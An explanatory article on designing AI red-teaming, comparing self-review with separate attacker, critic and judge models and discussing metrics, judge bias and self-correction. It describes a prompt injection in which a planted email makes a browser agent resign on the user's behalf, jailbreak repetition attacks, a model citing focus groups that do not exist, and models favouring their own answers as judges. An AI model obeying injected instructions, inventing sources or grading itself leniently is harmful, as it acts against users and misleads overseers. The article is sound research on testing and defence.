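# Designing adversarial red-teaming for AI systems: one model in both roles or separate adversaries

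## Who challenges and who is challenged

Red-teaming means attacking a system, or arguing against a piece of work, to find its faults before they do harm. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the United States military ran simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security specialists adopted the word for staged break-ins, and AI developers later did the same for their own tests. The entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

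People often use "red-teaming" in a narrow sense. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that events such as the DEF CON hacking conference, where attendees attacked language models by typing prompts, have made red-teaming seem to consist only of prompting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it more broadly. Under its definition, which *STAR* (2024) adopts, testers look for harmful capabilities and threats to infrastructure as well as harmful outputs.

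People at first did red-teaming by hand. Language models now do much of it, so the test's designer has to choose which model will act as the challenger. The options range from the model under test to a rival company's model.

### Two examples

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes tests of Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write such instructions. In one demonstration, the model placed an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request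 and resigned on the user's behalf.

The second example, from GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), involves no trickery. The charity evaluator gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI its research on six areas of global health and asked for weaknesses. It received about 15 criticisms of its water chlorination research. One was that floods fill water with sediment, which can weaken chlorine, and that none of the mortality trials took place in a severe flood year. GiveWell's water team had not considered this and thought it worth looking into. Another was that free chlorine dispensers might discourage local officials from investing in piped water. GiveWell found this plausible, but the model had supported it by citing 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that do not exist.

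### Four roles

The *target* is the model whose behaviour or output is being challenged. An *attacker* is a model that writes inputs meant to make the target fail. A *critic* is a model that lists faults in finished work. The *judge* decides whether a challenge succeeded, and can be a model, a simple program or a person. In the first example, the browser agent is the target. In the second, people produced the work, and GiveWell's researchers judged the criticisms, spending about an hour on each batch. If a model's report replaced GiveWell's, that model would be the target.

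Attacks and criticisms go wrong in different ways. An attacker writes an input, the target responds, and the judge checks what the target did, such as whether it sent the resignation letter. Failed attempts use little besides computing time, and an attacker that succeeds once in a thousand tries has still found a fault. A critic reviews finished work and makes claims that may be false, so somebody has to check them. GiveWell estimated that about 85% of the criticisms either rested on misunderstandings or seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions. By December 2025, its informal impression was that the share of relevant criticisms had risen to around 30%. Checking false alarms therefore takes real effort, and the judge needs to know the subject.

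It can also be hard to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the attacker asks for confidential data, the target may make some up, and a model acting as judge may mistake it for a leak. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a platform that pits attackers against defences, addresses this by giving the target known synthetic secrets that the judge can compare with any supposed leak. It also records whether the target or the filter around it stopped an attack. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal filter had a perfect defence record but had blocked nothing. The model behind it had refused all thirty attacks, so the run tested the model rather than the filter.

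### Where the practice came from

Researchers proposed having copies of one model argue with each other before they had language models attack each other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. They compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, the Go-playing program, is good, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, and so on until the score settles the matter. The agents train through self-play, improving by competing with each other. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accordingly describes the two debaters as instances of a single agent.

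The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and there is a formal analogy behind it. Let *H* be a judge who can only do easy checks, and *q* a question. With one agent, the judge can confirm an answer *x* only if *H(q, x)* is easy to check. With an opponent the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*

which means that there is an answer *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Longer debates add more alternations, and under optimal play a judge with modest powers can settle a very large class of problems (PSPACE, those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time). The important word is "every". The argument assumes an opponent who finds the winning reply if there is one, and a copy that holds the same false belief as the first speaker may never look for it.

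Irving and colleagues' own experiment could not test that, because its players were a search procedure and had no learned beliefs to share. The two players, one assigned to lie, saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on pixels the players chose. Later work, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained language models to debate through self-play.

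*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced attackers in the sense used here. One model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful answers. The target was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, turned into a chatbot with a hand-written prompt. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt, and the classifier was a small Gopher model fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

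The untrained attacker asked half a million questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew such replies, and the most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time. However, its questions had become repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", for example in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

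Four months later, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a single model to summarise passages, detect whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw, and assess whether someone else's criticism was valid. The model therefore served as author, critic and judge. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to a video game. People given the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them.

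Saunders and colleagues used one model as both author and critic because they expected that, with the same training, the critic would know about any mistake the author "knows about". In their measurements, though, the models' ability to describe flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad, so a critic may have the relevant knowledge and still not describe the flaw.

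### Degrees of separation

Even the early experiments varied in how similar the challenger was to the target. The table lists the usual arrangements, roughly from most to least similar. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and "developer's aims" means what the company trained its models to do, to refuse and to treat as a good answer.

| Challenger | Conversation | Weights | Training data | Developer's aims |
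|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target, in the same reply | same | same | same | same |
| The target, later in the same conversation | same | same | same | same |
| The same model in a new session | new | same | same | same |
| The same model under an assigned role | same or new | same | same | same |
| The same base model with separately trained weights | usually new | common base, different additions | same until the last stage | same in the base |
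| Another model of the same family | usually new | different | probably much in common | same |
| Another developer's model | usually new | different | may overlap | different |

In the first arrangement, the model answers and lists its own weak points in a single response, so the criticism is a continuation of the answer. In the second, the model reviews its answer in a separate turn, as happens when most users ask a chatbot to check what it has just written. Its context still contains everything that led up to the answer, including the instructions and its own earlier reasoning.

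A new session removes all that. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) gives the fresh copy only the finished piece and a standard checklist, and does not tell it who wrote the piece. The fresh copy also has much less to read, since Song puts a typical working conversation at more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the piece itself at 5,000 or fewer. But it has the same weights, so it presumably gets the same facts wrong. The material it reads may also come from the same model. ChatGPT was one of GiveWell's critics, and the critics read a literature overview that ChatGPT had compiled.

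Assigning a role means telling the model to act as, for example, an auditor or an intruder. This changes the model's instructions but not its weights. A role can be assigned in an existing conversation or a new one, so it does not really separate the challenger from the target more than a new session does. Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker is an example, since it was the target's own model with a different prompt.

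Training put the attacker in the next row, because it had started as Gopher but now had its own weights. Freezing the base model and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each role also separates the two and uses fewer computing resources. Either way, both roles inherit what the base model learned, including its errors. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compare adapters with two complete models and with a single set of weights trained to play both roles.

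Models of one family, such as a developer's large and small versions, have different weights but often share much of their data and training method. The small Gopher that judged the large one is an example. Two language models are most separate when they come from different developers, but Song (2026) cautions in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which tests review by another model, that a different developer does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors.

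### What "separate" can mean

The arrangements in the table tend to differ in several ways at once. Replacing a same-conversation reviewer with another company's model changes the context, the weights, the reviewer's ability and probably its instructions. If the new reviewer does better, any of these changes could be the reason.

In principle, context, instructions and weights can each vary alone. Context is the simplest to vary, by deleting the conversation while keeping the same model and instructions. In Song's notation, the reviewer's findings then depend on the artifact alone, *P*(findings | artifact), instead of on the artifact and the transcript *G* that produced it, *P*(findings | artifact, *G*). Instructions can be varied by giving the same model the same material and a new role. Weights are harder to vary alone because the comparison needs two models of equal skill, which are not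 readily available.

Song's experiments show how easily several factors can change at once. The fresh copy saw only the artifact, whereas the same-conversation reviewer had also seen the original request, so comparing the two changes both the context and what the reviewer knows about the task. Another condition, in which a fresh copy also sees the request, helps to separate these effects. Reviewers from other developers were run both with and without the request, but they also had different system instructions and differed in ability. Song concludes that none of the comparisons isolates the effect of using a different model. The first version of the paper mislabelled two of its conditions on these points.

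Ability can change with no change of weights at all. OpenAI's Atlas attacker does not have to get its injection right first time. It sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises and tries again before committing itself. The same attacker with a single blind attempt would be much weaker. OpenAI does not disclose those reasoning traces to outside users, so this attacker, a separately trained model, sees more of the target than any stranger could. Separation and access are different things, and a designer can have plenty of both. (OpenAI does not say whether the attacker and the agent started from the same base model.)

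A copy of the target has the target's habits built in, which Saunders and colleagues wanted in a critic. It also takes less work to set up, since Song's fresh-session review needs only one extra session, whereas a purpose-built attacker needs a training run. But Perez and colleagues noted that in their own method, biases learned from training data limit both the attacker and the judge. The attacker neglects certain topics, the judge misses certain harms, and if both come from the target's family, their gaps may well coincide with the target's own. A model from another family might fill those gaps, but it might also have learned the same mistakes from the same internet, or be worse at the job. How much each of these matters is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between critics and attackers, because a critic that shares the target's false belief will miss the error, while an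 attacker can find a working input by chance without understanding why it works.

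## Measuring challenge quality and comparing designs fairly

Designers have to score the challenges that a fresh copy and an outside model produce to find out which is the better challenger. Published comparisons mostly count the faults a critic finds or measure the share of attacks that work. Either measure can be misleading, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking.

### What makes a challenge good

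A criticism is valid if it is true, and an attack is valid if the target actually did what the attacker wanted. A valid criticism can still be trivial or already on the team's list of things to fix, so a good challenge is also severe (the fault would do real damage if it stayed), novel (the people responsible did not know about it) and useful (they can act on it).

How useful a challenge is depends on who receives it. A way to make a chatbot swear matters to a company that sells the chatbot to schools, but hardly matters to one that uses it to sort invoices. Some of the criticisms GiveWell received were not useful to it.

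In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured several of these qualities separately when they tested CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code. Paid programmers saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique covered every clear and severe problem, whether it caught a particular bug known in advance, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. During training, programmers who rated their own critiques were more generous than independent raters, so nobody rated their own in the evaluation.

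Somebody who knows the subject has to rate the severity of a critic's findings, because the critic's own ratings can be unreliable. In Song's cross-model experiment, reviewers labelled 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms major or critical.

### Counting faults and false alarms

Suppose a piece of work contains *E* real faults, and a critic reports *n* findings, of which *t* are real. Then:

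precision = *t* / *n*

recall = *t* / *E*

F1 = 2*t* / (*n* + *E*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low.

A critic can raise its recall by listing more possible faults. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reporting only the faults it is sure of can raise a critic's precision. F1 discourages both habits, but it gives a missed fault and a false alarm the same weight. This is rarely right, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while the effects of a missed fault might range from no harm to a death.

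When several reviews cover the same work, union recall is the share of real faults that at least one review finds. Adding a review can never lower it, so a higher score for two different models than for a single review doesn't show that using different models helps. The fair comparison is with two reviews by the same model.

Overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, is the number of faults both reviews find divided by the number that either finds. Low overlap can mean that two reviewers complement each other, but it can also mean that one of them is bad. If one review finds 40 faults and another finds 10 of those 40 and no others, the overlap is 25% even though the second review has added nothing.

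### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a document written by model A contains 100 planted errors. One team has A review it twice, in separate sessions, and another team has A and model B review it once each.

| | A twice | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by each review | 40 and 38 | 40 and 36 |
| Errors found by both | 26 | 18 |
| Errors found by either (union) | 52 | 58 |
| Overlap | 50% | 31% |
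| Distinct findings reported | 104 | 130 |
| False alarms | 52 | 72 |
| Precision | 50% | 45% |
| F1 | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Time spent on false alarms, at 5 minutes each | 260 minutes | 360 minutes |

Replacing A's second review with one by B finds six more errors, even though B alone does slightly worse than A. It also produces 20 more false alarms, which take 100 minutes to check, or about 17 minutes for each extra error. That is a small amount of time to spend on an error in a guide to drug doses, but a lot for one in an internal memo. F1 is slightly higher when A reviews twice, but it doesn't measure how much finding an error or saving an hour is worth to the team.

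If the two reviews missed errors independently, the share of errors found by at least one would be *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their separate recalls. By this formula, A twice would find about 63 errors, and A and B would find about 62. Both pairs find fewer than that, and the shortfall is much larger for A twice. The real pairs that Song measured also fell short. Some shortfall is likely with any two reviewers, because some errors are hard for everybody.

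### Planted and natural errors

Measuring recall requires a list of the real faults, which nobody has for most work. Researchers therefore plant errors at known places in finished work and count how many the critic reports.

This may flatter self-review. Suppose a model correctly writes that a treaty dates from 1648, and a researcher changes the date to 1658. A fresh copy of the model has the right date in its weights and a fair chance of spotting the change. Now suppose the model had believed in 1658 all along. The sentence on the page is the same, but the fresh copy has the same false belief and will probably read straight past it. A model's natural errors are ones it already failed to notice while writing, and planting leaves many of them out. An outside model may know the right date in either case, so a test made of planted errors can hide its main advantage. (Some natural errors are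 only slips, like a dropped minus sign, and a copy may well catch those on a second reading.)

It also matters who plants the errors. In Song's experiment, the model that wrote the documents also inserted the errors, so the test contained only errors that this model could think of. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries, which made the bugs subtler. But selecting bugs because one model misses them will make that model look worse than it is, and a rival look better.

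Planted errors can differ from natural ones in kind too. McAleese and colleagues compared their inserted bugs with bugs that human raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people to find, partly because somebody had already caught the natural ones once. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) compared planted and natural errors in mathematical reasoning. Of 74 naturally wrong solutions by GPT-4, only 7 contained a calculation error of the planted kind that carried through to later steps.

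When a critic finds a real fault that nobody planted, it is counted as a false alarm. In the invented example, if 20 of the 72 false alarms from A and B were real faults of this sort, and none of those from A twice were, the extra checking would have been worth the time.

A designer can get natural errors from work that a program can test, such as code, or by having people check every finding from every critic and pooling those that hold up. The pool leaves out any errors that all the critics missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same method can estimate the total number of errors. The estimate is the number found in one review times the number found in another, divided by the number found in both. It is too low when the two reviews tend to miss the same errors. For the invented document, which has 100 errors, the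 estimate is about 58 from running A twice (40 × 38 / 26) and 80 from running A and B (40 × 36 / 18).

McAleese and colleagues also tried their critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The figure was 6% when a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the critic had first picked out the suspicious answers, but both concern errors that occurred naturally.

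### Attack success rates

An attack success rate sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Usually it is the share of goals that the attacker reaches, and the number of attempts per goal varies from study to study, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

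1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1% and 392 attempts, this comes to 98%.

They chose 392 because of a published comparison between two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The first scored 89% and the second 31%, but the first had generated 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising, while the second had submitted a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then took Llama 2 7B, one of the most resistant models in another large study, and asked it each forbidden question 50 times at a setting that makes its answers more random. This worked for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the large study had scored 88%, with a somewhat different judge. Before claiming that a clever attacker beats a simple one, researchers should check that it beats plain repetition.

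Some attack goals may be invalid because the requests are not harmful. The same large study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering its ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be plainly allowed in two. When a target answers a harmless request, the answer still counts as a successful attack and inflates the success rate.

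Attackers can also refuse to attack. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues put the refusal rate of ordinary models at about 85% when asked to write attacks. The attacker they trained to be more willing still refused three times in 15 conversations, always against Google's Gemini. Gemini had therefore faced fewer real attacks than the other two targets, and its score was not comparable with theirs. This problem matters a great deal when the attacker is a copy of the target. The attacking copy of a well-behaved model may rarely succeed because it refuses to attack, and a careless reader would conclude that the target is robust.

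### Variety

A developer learns about only one weakness from forty successful attacks that all exploit it. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker that had this problem, repeatedly asking questions about being invisible.

Self-BLEU is a common measure of repetition. It scores each attack in a set by how many of its short word sequences also occur in the other attacks, then averages the scores, so a lower value means more varied wording. Embedding distance is meant to compare meanings instead. A model turns each attack into a list of numbers, its embedding *e*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The measure is the average of 1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) over all pairs of attacks.

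Both measures can easily overstate diversity. An attacker that repeatedly rewords one trick gets a good Self-BLEU score. One that applies the same trick to many topics does well on both measures, and random text may score best of all. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the size of the set, because each attack has more texts to match, so scores should only be compared between sets of equal size. At a minimum, the designer should compute both measures only on valid, successful attacks.

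Having people sort the successful attacks by the weakness they exploit and count the groups is more informative, though slower. To measure coverage, the designer can list possible harms before the test and report the share of them for which the attacker succeeded at least once.

### The judge is a third choice of model

If the judge is a model, the designer has a third model to choose, and reusing one of the first two is convenient. However, a model may judge its own work too leniently.

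Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was associated with an ability to recognise them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) explains that early tests of this kind had a weakness, because a model that writes the best summaries will correctly prefer its own.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got around this by holding the answer fixed. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each ranked all eight answers with the names removed. For every answer, the researchers calculated

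*D* = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Since a rank of 1 is best, a positive *D* means that the author ranked its own answer better than the other judges did. *D* averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked low. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly. Counting how often a judge ranks its own answer first instead would confuse bias with quality, because a strong model's answers often deserve first place.

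However, *D* cannot show who is right. If a model treats a wrong dose as correct, it will rank its own answer highly because the answer gives that dose.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass each test for a programming problem, then checked the verdicts by running the tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to wrongly judge that it would pass if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. This ratio needs careful interpretation. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so it presumably overrated other models' code very rarely, and dividing by such a small rate can produce a large ratio. The tests that GPT-5's own code failed were probably harder, too. Nine of the other eleven judges had ratios below 2. In a separate evaluation, a majority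 vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Roytburg and colleagues argue that such studies mostly measure confusion. A judge that could not answer a question may be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, it shows no self-preference. In reruns of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On one set of general requests, the remaining bias was zero for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model but about 12 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter version. These models are older and mostly smaller than those Ansari and colleagues used,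 so the control still needs to be run on current models.

The evidence on remedies conflicts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends larger judges and written-out reasoning to reduce harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning helps after applying their control, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not help on an instruction-following test.

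A judge that is a copy of the target will tend to approve the target's mistakes, whether because it favors its own answers or because it finds the same questions hard. For someone choosing a judge, the disputed cause of this bias matters mainly because it determines the remedy. A judge from another model family will help if the problem is favoritism. But if the questions are too hard for the copy, a different model that finds them just as hard won't help, and the designer needs a model that can do the task, a program, or a person.

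### How the judge changes the success rate

The choice of judge matters even when no model judges its own output. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four automated judges the same 596 responses, which people had already labelled as harmful or not. The success rates in the last column are calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
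|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | about 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this job | 84% | 97% | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, with instructions | 81% | 65% | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions | 94% | 17% | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with instructions | 89% | 6% | about 3% |

The three general-purpose judges are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a leading model would probably do better. Still, a reader who saw only the 3% and 53% figures would not know that they describe the same responses.

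Using one judge throughout does not make a comparison fair. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems are equally safe, with α at 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the first system scores 60% and the second 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system's responses, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second's. The same can happen with two attackers whose attacks draw out different styles of response.

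If people label a sample of responses for each system, the designer can estimate both error rates and solve for the true one:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier, which overcounts successes, and lowers the rate from 53% to 44%. Gao acknowledges that the correction increases the error for a judge that misses most successes.

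Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will almost certainly flag at least one of 392 harmless responses. This seems to have mattered in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). An attack that tries many random variations of a request looked like the strongest of those tested, but it became the weakest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

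They also report that four safety judges did little better than chance at matching 6,642 human labels. This overstates how poorly the judges would do in everyday use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals. More worryingly, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some kinds of request.

Disagreement between judges does not always matter. In Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues' pilot, three leading models served as judges, and pairs of them gave the same score on a five-point scale only 41% to 60% of the time. But they mostly disagreed about whether a refusal was flat or polite, and all three agreed on each of the four successful attacks. Agreement rates cannot replace checking a sample by hand.

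### A pilot protocol

A designer can test the options on their own kind of work before committing to one. The steps below are for critics, and the changes for attackers are at the end.

1. Write down what counts as a real fault, how to rate its severity, and roughly what a missed fault and a false alarm cost. The person who will act on the findings should help, and should later rate a sample for novelty and usefulness.

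2. Collect work from at least two models, A and B, and preferably from a third, C. Use natural errors where a program or an expert can establish them. Add planted errors if necessary, but have people or an unrelated model insert them, and report the two kinds separately.

3. Cross the reviewer with the context. Each piece gets four reviews: by its author in the original conversation, by its author in a new session, by the other model with a transcript of the conversation, and by the other model without it. Song's experiment had no outside reviewer that saw the conversation, so it could not show whether a change of model and a change of context add up.

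4. Give every reviewer the same instructions and the same information. If one new session includes the original request, all of them should. The reviews with the conversation contain the request anyway, so including it everywhere keeps the comparison clean.

5. Match ability. Choose A and B so that they find similar shares of the errors in C's work, which neither of them wrote. If no good match exists, use the crossed comparison described below.

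6. Match the number of calls. Compare A twice, B twice, and A with B. Without B twice, a gain from mixing could simply mean that B is better. Log tokens and checking time as well, since one model's call may use many times the computing of another's.

7. Decide in advance how to treat failed calls. Fourteen of Song's cross-model sessions crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and eight of those were in a single condition. Counting them as reviews that found nothing changes some of the results, so report the figures both ways.

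8. Have people check a sample of the matches between findings and known errors, without knowing which reviewer produced them. The sample should include findings that the matching program rejected. Song's program could credit a finding merely for pointing at the right line, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. If a model does the matching, take it from outside both families.

9. Compare the designs piece by piece. Calculate the difference between two designs on each piece, then average the differences and work out the uncertainty across pieces. Five errors in one document are not five independent tests.

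The crossed comparison in step 5 works because each model reviews both its own work and the other's. Let *r*(X, Y) be the recall of reviewer X on work by author Y. The effect of reviewing one's own work is

½ × [*r*(A, A) − *r*(A, B) + *r*(B, B) − *r*(B, A)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A finds 40% of the errors in its own work and 50% of those in B's, while B finds 34% in its own and 36% in A's. The formula gives −6, meaning that each model finds a smaller share of the errors in its own work than in the other's, by 6 points on average. On A's work alone, A would look like the better reviewer, by 40% to 36%, but the formula cancels out A's greater skill, along with any difference in how hard the two authors' errors are to find. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fully crossed design for a related purpose, with the judge's family as one of the factors.

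Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 119 paired observations to have a 90% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.3 standard deviations). With 30 pieces, as in Song's experiment, an effect would have to be about twice that size to have the same chance of being detected. A small pilot can rule out a disastrous design but will often fail to show which of two decent ones is better. Repeated runs help to show how much results vary by luck. In Song's data, three runs of the same fresh-session review matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors.

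Tests of attackers use goals instead of documents. Every attacker gets the same goals, number of attempts and access to the target, and the baseline is plain repetition of the request. The designer reports success on a single attempt and after all *K* attempts, counts the attacker's refusals separately, and has people label responses from every combination of attacker and target, including some that the judge called harmless. There is usually no equivalent of the original conversation, so the designer instead compares an attacker given the target's instructions or reasoning with one given only its replies.

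## A model reviewing its own work in the same conversation

The easiest way to get a critic is to ask the model that did the work to check it in the same conversation. There is no need to set up a second model or copy the work elsewhere, and the review is cheaper because the provider can reuse computation from earlier in the conversation.

### What the model carries into the review

A fresh copy of the model has the same weights, so any difference between its review and one in the original conversation must come from the text it reads. If the model misread a specification early on, the misreading is still in the conversation, followed by reasoning that makes sense if you accept it. Song suspects that this material anchors the review and leads the model to explain its choices when it should question them. The length of the conversation may also make the review worse, since models tend to use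 long inputs less well than short ones, and the middle of a long input least well.

The conversation also contains an answer that the model has already committed to. Chat systems label every passage as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model. The model's work is in the assistant's turn, but if it were pasted into a new session, it would be in the user's turn. Researchers can measure the effect of this position fairly easily because they can put any passage under either label. Some systems even let them write text into the assistant's turn that the model never produced, which is called prefilling.

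### Early results

Many early methods of self-correction assumed that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves, and their accuracy sometimes fell after they tried, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

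Other researchers had reported successes, and Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined why in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* Some methods had used the correct answers, including one that revised an answer only if it was wrong and so could never spoil a right one. Others had started from needlessly poor first attempts. Self-Refine, for instance, used faulty instructions or examples for some of its first answers and sound ones for the corrections. In work on removing toxic language, researchers often told the model to be harmless only when revising. After discounting such cases, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to May 2024 in which a model improved its own best answers on general tasks just by being prompted to criticise them.

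Some researchers divide self-correction into an initial answer, feedback on it, and a revision, and they find the problem in the feedback. Models can usually revise an answer well if the feedback is reliable. In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) likewise trace poor self-correction to a failure to find logical mistakes rather than a failure to fix known ones. This is a problem for red-teaming because the critic's job is to find mistakes.

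None of this shows why the model misses the mistake. It may lack the knowledge to recognize it, in which case rearranging the conversation won't help, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. For example, the error might be the answer that 1 + 1 makes 3. In one version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own turn and lets the model continue. In Tsui's illustration, the model politely corrects the user, but it stops without correcting the error when it is in its own turn.

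A model that corrects the user's error evidently has the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui therefore defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's turn) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message)

where *P* is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. (If the model never corrects the user either, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.) Claude Sonnet 4, for example, recovered from 99.7% of errors on trivial questions when they were in the user's message and 42.7% when they were in its own turn. Its blind spot on those questions was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

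The main test covered 14 open models, none of them "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives average accuracy and the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error.

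| Task | Error in the model's turn | Same, with "Wait" added | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from nearly every error in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, recovered from almost none. Few closed models allow prefilling, but Tsui tested two from Anthropic and found that the blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

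These numbers apply most directly to a model that is expected to notice its mistakes as it writes. When the error was in the model's own turn, nobody asked for a check and the model could stop, whereas when the error was in the user's message, the model was expected to reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the label on the text from the effect of starting a new turn. The numbers apply less directly to a user asking a model to check its work, because that request starts a new turn, which alone may recover some of the loss.

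Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. So the models often had the knowledge but needed a cue to check again. However, every test item contained an error, so the test cannot show how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk.

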